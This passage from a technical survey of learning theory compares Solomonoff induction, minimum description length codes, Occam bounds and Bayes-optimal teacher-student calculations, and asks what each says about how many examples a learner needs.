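A further theorem in the paper shows that an engineer cannot, except by luck, invent a rival that carries a lot of new information about x. If a program of r bits produces p with the help of q and any number of coin tosses, the expected value of MI^q(p : x) is at most r, again up to a constant. The chance that MI^q(p : x) exceeds this limit by 20 bits is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that engineers, like other physical processes, do nothing that a computer could not do. If so, any method an engineer could devise from existing knowledge is already among the short programs that M^q averages over.

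### A floor of unknown height

The theorem also implies that every predictor must lose at least as much as M^q, minus a constant and the information that the predictor's code adds to q. Ingenuity alone therefore cannot get far below the loss of M^q. This bound limits only what anyone can infer from the information in q. A research programme can lower it by collecting more information, as when biologists publish a new set of measurements.

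The bound also gives no number of examples, mainly because nobody can compute the floor on loss. Running more programs can only raise the estimate of the probability M^q(x), so every estimate of the loss starts too high and comes down. If a trained model loses one bit per letter on some new text, the floor is at most about one bit per letter. It could be 0.9 or 0.1, and no general procedure can establish that further search would not lower the estimate. A forecaster needs the floor to know how much better than today's model a learner could be, but even the floor is a total loss in bits, not a number of examples.

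The hidden constants add some uncertainty. They depend only on U and are the lengths of a few fixed instructions, such as the one for running p as a program. Ebtekar and colleagues say that a suitable choice of U makes them all small, though they give no values. If people disagree about U, they can put interpreters for several candidates on the tape, and selecting one then adds only the length of an index. This improves on the classical theory, in which the constant could include an interpreter for any language.

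Some of the arbitrariness moves into q, however, because the length of a pointer depends on how the tape is arranged. The paper's example is Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself, unless that book were on display. A tape that gave misleading theories short pointers would slow learning, as a badly chosen language would. The paper replies that q is a fact about the learner's situation, not something a theorist picks. This is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't guarantee that existing knowledge makes new problems easy.

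Storing past data on the tape is also different from learning from them. After a learner has predicted a long run of zeros, the probability it gives to a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the zeros are instead stored on q and the learner starts a fresh sequence, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive level, however many zeros are stored. This is because the learner still gives weight to a predictor that always predicts a 1, and only data from the new sequence can count against that predictor. Restarting for each task gives every task its own guarantee, but over 1,000 tasks the theorem allows 1,000 times as much total regret.

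Finally, the theorem applies to log loss, not to the number of wrong answers, which is what most tests measure. In a binary sequence of 1,000 symbols, every symbol could be the one to which M^q assigns the lower probability. A learner that always guesses the more probable symbol would then be wrong 1,000 times. One of the two trivial predictors "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least 500 times, though its code contains almost no information. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing one of any length requires the incomputable values of M^q. They leave open what bound might hold for other ways of scoring.

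### Reliability, optimality and approximation

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes two goals for a universal method. A method is universally reliable if, whatever process generates the data, it does not do much worse than someone who knows the process. It is universally optimal if, whatever the data, it does not do much worse than any other method. The convergence theorem guarantees reliability when the source is computable, and background knowledge strengthens that guarantee. If the learner is given such knowledge q as input, its expected regret is at most the length of the shortest description of the source given q.

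This would be the more useful quantity for estimating how much data a task requires. But Ebtekar and colleagues consider it weak, because the world may contain a great deal that q does not reveal, and they say this weakness contributed to earlier scepticism about Solomonoff induction. Their main theorem is therefore about optimality. It assumes nothing about the source and would hold even in a world where every available method failed.

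Sterkenburg's investigation starts from an argument by Hilary Putnam, which philosophers generally take to prove that no universal prediction method can exist. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a binary sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor loses at least one bit on each symbol, yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the whole sequence and could have predicted it without loss. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem for computable sequences only because no computer can run it.

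Two common defences of Solomonoff induction as a practical standard conflict with each other. Its defenders usually say that the arbitrary choice of language matters less and less because the predictions of different universal computers converge as data accumulate, and that the method is useful despite being incomputable because we can approximate it. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. They can then go on disagreeing however much data they share, so the influence of a badly chosen language may not wear off. One could admit only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but that would be a further assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

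Adding q does not remove the dilemma, because any system that engineers build from it will be computable. Putnam's argument then gives a computable sequence that the system fails to learn to predict. This objection is serious if M^q is a target, since systems that approach it in some sense need not inherit its guarantees. The objection matters little if M^q is used as a floor on loss, because its loss limits what accessible predictors can achieve whether or not anyone can run it.

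A more technical criticism is that Solomonoff's predictor does not always converge. Hutter and Muchnik found that, when the source is a fair coin, it can fail to converge on certain Martin-Löf random sequences, which are sequences that pass every algorithmic test of randomness. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends the result to any computable source that meets a boundedness condition, and considers it a further reason not to treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning.

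These failures to converge matter little for questions about the amount of data needed. The convergence theorem guarantees convergence with probability one, and the exceptional sequences have a combined probability of zero, so the bounds on expected error still hold. A failure to converge also doesn't imply a large regret. A predictor can keep deviating from the correct probability of 50 per cent while its gains from lucky deviations offset its losses from unlucky ones.

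### Whether real data are simple

In 2024, Micah Goldblum and colleagues gave a more empirical response to No Free Lunch. They argued that real data sets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure, which is why one class of models can generalise across many domains. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why we should expect it to remain low. Success on past data sets does not prove that the next one will be simple, by the same counting argument that applied to the thousand solved problems.

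The first of these objections is much weaker when there is a lot of data. The chance that any program could shorten a random data set, such as a record of coin tosses, by 1,000 bits is below one in 2^1,000. Ordinary compression software shortens large collections of text by billions of bits. Switching to another widely used programming language might change that saving by thousands or even millions of bits, but we would still conclude that the text has a great deal of structure. With a data set of only a few hundred bits, however, the choice of language could determine whether there seems to be any structure at all.

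The second objection is logically valid, but it applies equally to every forecast, including those about AI. For estimating how much data a learner needs, Goldblum's claim has the advantage that people can measure how much actual data compresses. But the compressed size is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

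## Minimum description length and the price of each parameter

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, avoids the incomputability of Kolmogorov complexity by replacing the general programming language with a more limited one. Grünwald writes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the language should be restricted enough that one can always calculate the shortest description it allows, but rich enough to express most of the patterns one expects. Such a language will miss some patterns. A code for fitting polynomials, for instance, cannot compress the digits of π. But the restriction lets statisticians calculate description lengths and convert some of them into numbers of examples.

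### A biased coin in two parts

The oldest version of MDL is the two-part code. It picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. The second term is the log loss of H on the data.

Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 700 heads. Encoding the tosses takes 1,000 bits if we assume the coin is fair, and 881 bits if we assume it has a 70 per cent chance of heads. But the sender also has to tell the receiver the bias. A rough value takes few bits to state but raises the log loss, and beyond a certain precision, extra digits take more bits than they save. The table shows this trade-off for a coin with a bias near 70 per cent when the sender picks from equally spaced values.

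| Bits for stating the bias | Average bits lost to rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Using four or five bits to state the bias gives the shortest total, about 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than with a fair coin. If there were only 510 heads, stating a bias of 51 per cent would take about five bits and save only 0.3, so the fair coin would be the better model under MDL. Stating the bias starts to shorten the description at about 540 heads.

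As Grünwald warns, the choice of code for the hypotheses is somewhat arbitrary, and this is the method's weak point. For example, if all 1,000 tosses are heads, the closest of the 16 equally spaced probabilities of heads that four bits can express is about 97 per cent. Encoding the tosses with that value takes 46 more bits than encoding them with a probability of 100 per cent.

### Codes that do not state the parameter

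A two-part code also wastes codewords. The sender could describe the same tosses with any of the 16 biases but uses only the one that gives the shortest description, so the probabilities that correspond to the codewords in use add up to less than 1. One-part codes avoid this by assigning probabilities directly to the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe three main kinds, and the first is the Bayes mixture, which here averages the probability of the tosses over all possible biases.

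Another is the normalized maximum likelihood code. It takes each possible sequence's probability under the coin that fits it best, then divides by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences. For two tosses, the best coin for HH always lands heads and gives HH probability 1, and the best coin for HT is fair and gives HT probability 1/4. The sum over all four sequences is 2.5.

| Sequence | Best-fitting coin | Normalized maximum likelihood | Bayes mixture |
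|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| HT | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| TH | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| TT | 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 |

The regret of this code against the best-fitting coin is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, on every sequence. Any code that gives one sequence a higher probability must give another a lower one, so no code can have a smaller worst-case regret. This is a necessity bound, though it is measured in bits, not examples. For 1,000 tosses, the bound is about 5.3 bits.

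The mixture in the table uses Jeffreys' prior, which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1. Its worst-case regret is slightly higher, at 1.42 bits. It can also be read as the third kind of code, a predict-as-you-go code, which estimates the bias from the tosses so far and uses that estimate to predict the next one. The plain proportion of heads would be a bad estimate, because if every toss so far was heads, it gives tails probability zero, and the first tails would incur an infinite loss. Estimating the chance of heads as (heads + 1/2)/(tosses + 1) avoids this, and Grünwald and Roos note that the resulting code is identical to the mixture with Jeffreys' prior. The length of a predict-as-you-go code is the learner's total log loss while it was learning.

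One-part codes can still require arbitrary choices. For normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean, the sum in the normalized maximum likelihood code is infinite. Statisticians can make it finite by choosing weights for the parameter values, which Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, but the code is then short only if the parameter value that best fits the data has a high weight.

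A one-part code is usually only slightly shorter than a two-part code. *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences* (2011) gives a formula for the average difference, which is about one bit for a model with one parameter and six bits for a model with 1,000.

### Half a log n for each parameter

The five bits in the coin example are an instance of a general rule. Suppose the sender rounds a parameter to a grid with spacing w. Picking a grid point takes log(1/w) bits, up to a constant. Near the best fit, the log loss is a smooth curve with a flat bottom, so an error of size w adds a loss proportional to w² per example, or a·n·w² over n examples for some constant a. The sum

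log(1/w) + a·n·w²

is smallest when w is proportional to 1/√n. The parameter then costs log √n = (1/2) log n bits, plus a constant. A model with k such parameters costs about

(k/2) log n bits.

Random variation in n examples shifts an estimated parameter by about 1/√n, so digits beyond that precision would mostly describe noise. Each fourfold increase in data makes one more bit per parameter worth stating. With a million examples, each parameter takes about ten bits to state.

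In Rissanen's original scheme, as *Joint fixed-rate universal lossy coding and identification of continuous-alphabet memoryless sources* explains, the coder finds the best-fitting parameters, rounds them to a suitable precision and encodes the data with the result. The rule of (1/2) log n bits per parameter also agrees with *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets* (2014), which gives the smallest possible worst-case regret for independent symbols from an alphabet of size d as about ((d−1)/2) log n. For a million independent bytes, d is 256 and not knowing their frequencies adds about 2,540 bits, or 0.0025 bits per byte.

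Minimum description length can also be used to choose the degree of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 99 can pass exactly through 100 points with different x-values, but it usually predicts new points badly. With 100 points, each extra coefficient adds about 3.3 bits to the description. If the noise is normally distributed, the coefficient shortens the total description only if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 4.5 per cent.

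With n examples, encoding k parameters takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits, and the nth example adds about k/(2n ln 2) bits to this length. The excess loss per example therefore falls to 0.01 bits after about 72 examples per parameter. This calculation treats k as fixed while n becomes large, so it isn't reliable for a neural network with more parameters than training examples.

Rissanen proved a converse in 1984. For any code, practical or not, and any small fraction r, the expected regret is at least (1−r)(k/2) log n for all parameter values except a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem requires that the possible parameter values fill a k-dimensional region, that k stays fixed, and that some method can estimate the parameters with errors of about 1/√n that follow the central limit theorem.

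The exceptions exist because a code can give extra weight to particular parameter values. If a code gives one thousandth of its weight to a coin whose chance of heads is exactly 1/3, it needs at most ten bits more than the ideal code for that coin, however long the data. But at most 1,000 values can receive that much weight, because the weights add up to 1. *The Redundancy of a Computable Code on a Noncomputable Distribution* (2009) shows that, for almost every parameter value under the prior, even the shortest program for the data is eventually at most a constant number of bits shorter than the Bayes mixture's code.

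The rule also shows how loose the Solomonoff bound of K(μ) bits can be. If a coin's bias has 1,000 random binary digits, K(μ) is about 1,000. After a million tosses, though, a good mixture has used only about ten bits more than a code that knows the bias, because the later digits have had no noticeable effect on the data. It would take about 2^2000 tosses for all 1,000 digits to matter.

The converse comes closest so far to what a forecaster needs, because it limits every learner that knows the family of sources but not the parameters. Applying it to a task, however, requires knowing that the source belongs to a smooth family with k parameters and that its parameter values are not exceptional. A statistician may accept these assumptions for coin tosses or measurement errors, but no one has shown that they hold for written language.

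### From bits to examples

A theorem known as the Occam bound turns a description length directly into a number of labelled examples. Suppose the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and call a hypothesis bad if it would be wrong on more than a fraction ε of that distribution. A bad hypothesis gets m examples right with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2^K predictors have a description of K bits or fewer. The chance that any bad one among them fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^K · e^(−εm). This is below δ if

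m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If some rule of K bits is correct, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the examples picks one of at most K bits, so the bound applies.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, an error rate of at most 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is (693.1 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 69,600 examples. Most of this total comes from the description length, since each bit adds about 69 examples. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million raises the total only to about 70,700. A tenfold lower error rate requires ten times as many examples.

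The learner must fix its code before it sees the examples. Otherwise it could assign a one-bit codeword to any rule that happened to fit, such as one of the cubic functions that Ebtekar and colleagues constructed to match their three observations. They compare this to a student who proposes a class containing only the function that fits. The student could then set K = 0 in the bound, but the guarantee would be false.

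The 69,600 examples are sufficient but not necessary. The proof adds up the failure chances of all 2^1000 rules as if no two could fail together, although many of them make nearly the same predictions. Suppose the rule is "yes if the number is above t", where the threshold t has 1,000 random binary digits. A learner that sets its threshold at the smallest number labelled "yes" needs about 300 examples for the same guarantee, because it fails only if no example falls in the 1 per cent of cases just above t. (If "yes" applies to less than 1 per cent of cases, the learner can always answer "no".) About 300 examples would be enough even if t had a million digits. A different code might also give the true rule a much shorter description.

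The result also depends on how one measures K for a trained model. Storing 100 million parameters at 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits, for which the Occam bound would require about 111 billion examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) instead measures description length by predict-as-you-go coding, which adds up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtracts the final model's loss on the same data. The expected difference is an upper bound on the bits needed to describe the trained parameters, given the training algorithm, and it can be much smaller than the stored file. The paper uses this length to bound how far test error can exceed training error, and this bound applies even if the model does not fit every example.

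### One model or an average of many

Because two-part codes are only a few bits longer than mixtures, one might expect the best single model to predict almost as well as the average. Poland and Hutter proved that it can do far worse. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, consider a learner that picks the model with the shortest total description at each step and uses it to predict the next symbol. If the true source is on the list with prior weight w, the total expected squared error is at most

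- ln(1/w) for the Bayes mixture, and
- 21/w for the single MDL model.

These bounds are about 7 and 21,500 for one of 1,024 equally weighted models, and 693 and more than 10^302 for a source with a 1,000-bit description.

The second bound reflects a real weakness of MDL, not just a loose proof. Suppose there are 1,024 machines, each with a ten-bit description. The true machine prints ones forever, and each of the others prints ones until a different switching time and zeros afterwards. An MDL learner that breaks ties badly may always pick the machine that is about to switch. That machine fits all the past data, but it predicts a 0 and the next symbol is a 1. The learner then picks the next machine due to switch, and makes 1,023 wrong guesses in total. The mixture initially gives a 1 a probability of 1,023/1,024, and its total loss never exceeds ten bits.

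*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains the difference between choosing one model and taking a weighted vote when the models are deterministic. A wrong prediction by the chosen model may rule out only that model, but a wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true model is number m on the list and weights fall as 1/m², choosing one model can lead to about m errors, compared with about 2 log₂ m for the weighted vote. For the 1,024th model, that is roughly 1,000 errors compared with 20.

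Randomness does not always remove the gap. Poland and Hutter construct a list of a million or so coins, all but one slightly biased towards heads. If the true coin is the fair one, MDL's squared error in the probability of heads adds up to at least 11,900, while the mixture's adds up to at most about 7. MDL's total is misleading, though, because its error at step n is only about 1/n. Reaching the total would take an astronomical number of tosses, so no one could observe more than a tiny part of it.

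Poland and Hutter therefore consider this case tolerable in practice, but not the one with the switching machines. They report that for independent, identically distributed data, the error always falls quickly if the prior weights shrink fast enough along the list. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) gives conditions on the prior under which MDL's total error for coin-like sources is comparable to the mixture's. The exponential gap is therefore a risk mainly for data with long-range structure, where a model can fit for a long time and then suddenly start predicting badly.

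The comparison matters for AI because, as Poland and Hutter note, training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then using it alone approximates single-model MDL. Averaging would require many networks. Their theorem suggests that averaging could sometimes greatly reduce the data needed, but it does not show that today's networks need anything like exponentially more data than averaging would.

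Hutter's 2009 paper also proves that if the true source is on a countable list, the predictions of the single models MDL selects converge to the truth with probability one, even for events in the unlimited future. The data need not be independent or come from a stable process. MDL may keep switching between models forever, but the differences between their predictions vanish. A company that deploys a trained system without further learning would want this kind of guarantee.

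However, the theorem does not give the number of examples needed, and no theorem could in general, because two models can make the same predictions for any number of examples before they differ.

It also assumes that the list contains the true model. Grünwald considers it an advantage of MDL that a code length has a clear meaning even if no model is true. Hutter objects that MDL can certainly be used in that case but will work well only if some model is close to the truth. Grünwald and Roos later partly concede this, writing that both MDL and Bayesian methods can perform poorly when all the models are wrong, unless the methods are modified.

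### Nearly shortest descriptions

For rich classes of models, finding the shortest description is so hard that real systems settle for one that is nearly the shortest. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask when this is good enough. They consider a learner that tries to minimise

λ · L(model) + L(data | model),

where a larger λ (lambda) penalises complex models more heavily. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1.

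If the learner always comes within a fixed number of bits C of the minimum and λ is at least 1, its total expected squared error remains finite. The bound is

336 · λ · 2^(C/λ) / w,

where w is again the prior weight of the true source. With λ = 1, missing the minimum by ten bits multiplies the bound by 1,024. Raising λ to 7 reduces this factor to about 19, so a stronger preference for simple models makes up for much of the careless search. Li and colleagues also show that, apart from constants, the worst case really is this bad. Because of the factor 1/w, the theorem is useful for deciding which approximations are safe but not for estimating how many examples a complex source requires.

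With λ below 1, the learner can fail completely. If λ is 1/2, a record of n fair coin tosses adds n bits to the total as data but only about n/2 bits as part of the model. The learner can therefore keep choosing models that store every toss so far and predict the next one with certainty. Its predictions then never get closer to the true probability of 50 per cent.

If the search can miss the shortest description by a fixed percentage, the learner may never settle on the right model, whatever the value of λ. Suppose it accepts any description within 1 per cent of the shortest. After a million tosses of a fair coin, this allows about 10,000 extra bits. A model that puts the chance of heads at 55 per cent needs only about 7,300 extra bits, so the learner may choose it. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of tosses, so even a compressor that came within 1 per cent of the shortest possible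 length on every file could keep making this error however much data it saw. This is a worst case, and a particular search method may do better.

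## Bayes-optimal learning when the family of problems is known

The bounds for mixtures and MDL must hold for every source on the list, even the hardest. If we also know how often each source occurs, we can define the best possible average performance. The Bayes-optimal learner achieves this average, and no other learner can beat it, however much computation it uses. Researchers have calculated this limit for several families of neural networks, so we can see how far practical training methods are from it on those families.

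### The best prediction on average

Suppose a parameter θ comes from a known prior distribution, and the data come from the source that θ describes. The posterior predictor P̂ is the Bayes mixture whose initial weights are this prior. After some data, its weights form the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of θ given that data.

Let P* be the prediction of someone who knows θ, and let Q be the prediction of any rival learner. Whatever symbol y comes next,

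log(P*(y)/Q(y)) = log(P*(y)/P̂(y)) + log(P̂(y)/Q(y)).

The left side is the rival's regret against the informed predictor, and the first term on the right is the posterior predictor's regret. The learner knows neither θ nor the next symbol, so we average over both. Given the past data, y comes next with probability P̂(y), so the last term averages to the relative entropy between P̂ and Q, which is never negative. The rival's average loss is therefore at least as large as P̂'s. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) base their theory of learning in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* on this result.

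For example, suppose a coin has either a 90 or a 50 per cent chance of heads, and the tosses so far make the two equally probable. The posterior predictor gives heads a probability of 70 per cent. A learner that assumes the first possibility and gives heads a probability of 90 per cent loses, on average, 0.22 bits more on the next toss. If the coin does have a 90 per cent chance of heads, that learner does better than P̂, which is consistent with the theorem because it only rules out doing better on average over the prior.

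The same reasoning applies to other measures of performance. To make the fewest wrong guesses, a learner should choose the label with the highest posterior probability, and to minimise squared error it should predict the posterior mean.

### Total loss equals information gained

The mutual information between θ and the data is the number of bits that the data reveal about θ on average. Its formula is the average of

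log(P(data | θ) / P(data)).

The numerator is the probability that the informed predictor gives to the whole data set, and the denominator is the probability that the posterior predictor gives to it. The average is therefore also the posterior predictor's expected total regret, so an optimal learner's expected regret in bits equals the number of bits it learns about θ on average.

For a mixture of 1,024 equally likely rules, the mixture inequality limited the regret to ten bits. The identity gives the exact expected regret at any point. If each label rules out half of the remaining rules, the regret grows by one bit per label for the first ten labels, then stops growing. If each rule instead answers "yes" on only one input, different for each rule, the expected regret after trying 512 of these inputs is 5.5 bits. Half the time the learner finds the right input and learns all ten bits about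 the rule, and otherwise it learns only one.

The identity also applies to a parameter that can take any real value. Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each observation equals θ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Then n observations provide (1/2) log₂(1+n) bits of information about θ, or 5.0 bits for 1,000 observations. For large n, this grows as (1/2) log₂ n per parameter, as in MDL.

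Mutual information is hard to calculate for complicated models, so Jeon and Van Roy bound it with a rate-distortion function. For independent examples, R(ε) is the smallest amount of information about θ that allows predictions with an average excess loss of ε per example. The total excess loss over n examples is then at most

R(ε) + εn

for every ε, and at least the smaller of R(ε) and εn. The upper bound has the same form as a two-part code, with one term for learning a rough version of θ and another for the roughness. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) works out R(ε) for the example with normal noise. With 1,000 observations, the best choices of ε put the total between 3.8 and 5.7 bits, and the exact value is 5.0.

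The information a learner gains from labels also limits how many wrong answers it gives. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues prove in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* that, when labels have no noise, the optimal learner's chance of error on the next label is at most half the number of bits it expects to gain from that label. They also prove a lower bound, so if the expected gain is 0.1 bit, the chance of error is between 1.3 and 5 per cent.

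### A perceptron that learns from a perceptron

Researchers often use a teacher-student model to calculate an optimal error rate in full. They give one network, the teacher, random weights and use it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, learns from these examples to predict the teacher's labels on new inputs. The student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution of its weights, but not the weights themselves, so its prior is correct by construction.

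The simplest case is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. After m examples, many perceptrons still fit all the labels. What physicists call the Gibbs algorithm picks one of them at random, while the Bayes-optimal learner takes a majority vote of all of them. Statistical physics gives the following error rates when d is large.

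| Examples per weight (m/d) | Error of the majority vote | Error of a random consistent perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 34% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.62% |

With many examples per weight, Haussler and colleagues find an error of 0.44d/m for the vote and 0.62d/m for the random choice. The ratio of √2 comes from geometry. The teacher and a random consistent student are both scattered around the average of all consistent perceptrons. In many dimensions, their deviations from this average are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the teacher and student are √2 times as far from each other as from the average. The error rate is proportional to this distance when the distance is small.

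To reach 1 per cent error, the optimal student needs about 44 examples per weight and the random one about 62. A perceptron with the widest possible margin between the two classes needs about 50. Perfect inference therefore saves less than 30 per cent of the data needed when picking a random solution that fits, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, found that the advantage also approaches √2 when the labels are noisy.

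### Hidden units and the hard region

The committee machine is a network that outputs the majority vote of K perceptrons, all given the same input. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) calculated how well an optimal student can learn from a committee with random weights. They compared this limit with the performance of approximate message passing (AMP), a fast algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of each weight. Many researchers believe that no fast algorithm does better than AMP on this problem, though nobody has proved it.

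With two hidden units and few examples, even the optimal student cannot tell the units apart and gives both the same weights. At about 2.04 examples per input, or roughly one per weight, it starts to distinguish them, which is called specialisation, and its error then falls quickly.

If all the weights are either +1 or −1, the optimal student can predict perfectly once it has 1.54 examples per input. No learner can identify the weights with fewer than 1.33 examples per input, because each input has two unknown weights, or two bits, and a label ("yes", "no" or a tie) carries at most 1.5 bits. AMP needs 1.99 examples per input, about 30 per cent more than the optimal student.

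The gap is much larger when there are many hidden units. The optimal student's error levels off at about 28 per cent until the student has 7.65 examples per weight. The error then drops suddenly and eventually falls as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight. AMP's error stays at about 28 per cent until the number of examples per weight is of the order of K.

For instance, a committee with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has a million weights. If the formulas for very large networks hold at this size, the optimal student's error drops at 7.65 million examples and is about 1.25 per cent at 100 million. AMP's error would still be 28 per cent at 10 million examples and would improve only at a number on the order of 100 million. With ten times as many hidden units, AMP would need about ten times as many examples per weight, but the optimal student would not. The potential saving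 in data therefore grows without limit as hidden units are added, but a fast algorithm may be unable to achieve it.

### Wide networks and gradient descent

These committees have few hidden units compared with inputs. In a wide network the two numbers are similar, so the number of weights grows as the square of the number of inputs. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) studied wide teachers with random weights and found that simple kernel methods are optimal when the number of examples is only proportional to the number of inputs. For example, a teacher with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has a million weights, and no student given a few thousand examples could imitate it much better than linear regression does.

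Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved a case with more data. Each hidden unit in their teacher squares its weighted sum, and the network adds up the results. With d inputs, h hidden units and no noise, an optimal student learns the function perfectly from about

dh − h²/2 examples if h is at most d, and d²/2 examples if h is larger.

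With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, this is 375,000 examples for 500,000 weights. With 10,000 hidden units, it is 500,000 examples for 10 million weights, or one for every 20. The student needs so few examples because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 table of numbers determines the function, and only about 500,000 of its entries are independent. The number of weights can therefore be a poor guide to how much data a network needs.

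Maillard and colleagues also designed a fast algorithm that reached the optimal error in every case they examined, so this problem has no known hard region. They then trained networks with 100 and 200 inputs by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in steps to reduce the training error. Without noise, gradient descent's squared error was almost exactly twice the optimum. In many simpler models, a random solution that fits the data also has twice the optimal squared error, so they conjecture that gradient descent from a random start picks such a solution. Averaging the predictions from 64 random starts brought the error close to the optimum.

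A student with twice the optimal error can need only slightly more data to reach the same accuracy. With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, the formulas imply that an optimal student needs about 365,000 examples to reduce its squared error to 2 per cent of the starting value, while a student with twice the optimal error needs about 370,000. Both learn the function perfectly at 375,000.

With noisy labels, averaging over starting points brought the error close to the optimum only when there were few examples. Once there were more than about 0.3d² examples, every starting point led to the same function, so averaging no longer helped. The error stayed above the optimum even when Maillard and colleagues added a penalty for large weights.

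Other activation functions can make training much harder. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to almost any activation function. With few examples, the optimal student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. For many activation functions, it can specialise once the number of examples passes a critical value, and its error then falls faster. In some tests, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, needed training time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs to find the specialised solution. The evidence of difficulty was less clear for other distributions of the output weights.

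*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the calculation to networks with several layers. Specialisation starts in the layers nearest the input and spreads to the deeper ones, but training algorithms can again get stuck at worse solutions. Most of these results for wide networks come from heuristic methods from physics, which agree well with simulations but lack full proofs.

Gradient training may do better on other random networks. Jeon and Van Roy cite a 2022 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which Adam trained student networks on data from a teacher network with one hidden layer. With the best student width, the data needed grew at the rate that information theory predicts, though the amount could still exceed the prediction by a large constant factor.

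### The cost of a wrong prior

Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the teacher's model outside such experiments. A learner with the wrong prior is one of the alternatives considered in the optimality proof, and its extra loss at each step is the relative entropy between P̂ and its own prediction. For any amount of data, the expected total extra loss is at most the relative entropy between the true prior and the learner's prior.

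A learner that knows nothing about the prior can prepare for the least favourable one. Jeon and Van Roy prove a version of the redundancy-capacity theorem, which states that the smallest worst-case expected regret equals the largest mutual information that any prior could produce. For 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, this regret is about 4.6 bits. The bound of 5.3 bits for the normalized maximum likelihood code is higher because it must hold for every sequence, not just on average.

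But a prior that is safe in the worst case can require far more examples than a better-informed one. Jeon and Van Roy compare a task in which the label depends on only one input with one in which it depends on all of them. Suppose the teacher is a perceptron that has 1,000 inputs but uses only the sign of one. A student whose prior treats all directions alike needs about 44,000 examples to reach 1 per cent error, as it would for any other perceptron of this size. A student whose prior includes only single-input rules has 2,000 rules to consider. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is about 0.2 per cent.

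The better prior reduces the data needed by a factor of about 2,000, while using a given prior optimally saved only a factor of 1.4 over choosing a random consistent solution. A student could also divide its prior equally between the two possibilities. It would then add at most one bit to its total loss, whichever was true, and would still need only about 20 examples in the simple case. The difficulty is thinking of the right family in advance and having enough compute when the list of families is long.

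Experience with related tasks can give a learner a better prior. Suppose there are 1,024 families of 1,024 rules each, all equally likely, and 100 tasks all come from the same unknown family. A learner that starts afresh each time may lose 20 bits per task, or 2,000 in total. A learner that remembers the family has to identify it only once, so it loses at most 10 + 100 × 10 = 1,010 bits in total. The saving depends on the tasks having a common structure. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) applies Jeon and Van Roy's framework to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

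### Sources more complex than the model

The true source may also be outside the learner's family, so the learner gives it no weight. More data then cannot remove all the excess loss. Jeon and Van Roy argue that this is normal for language models. They note that larger models trained on more text keep getting better, and they take this as evidence that the source of the text is more complex than any model so far.

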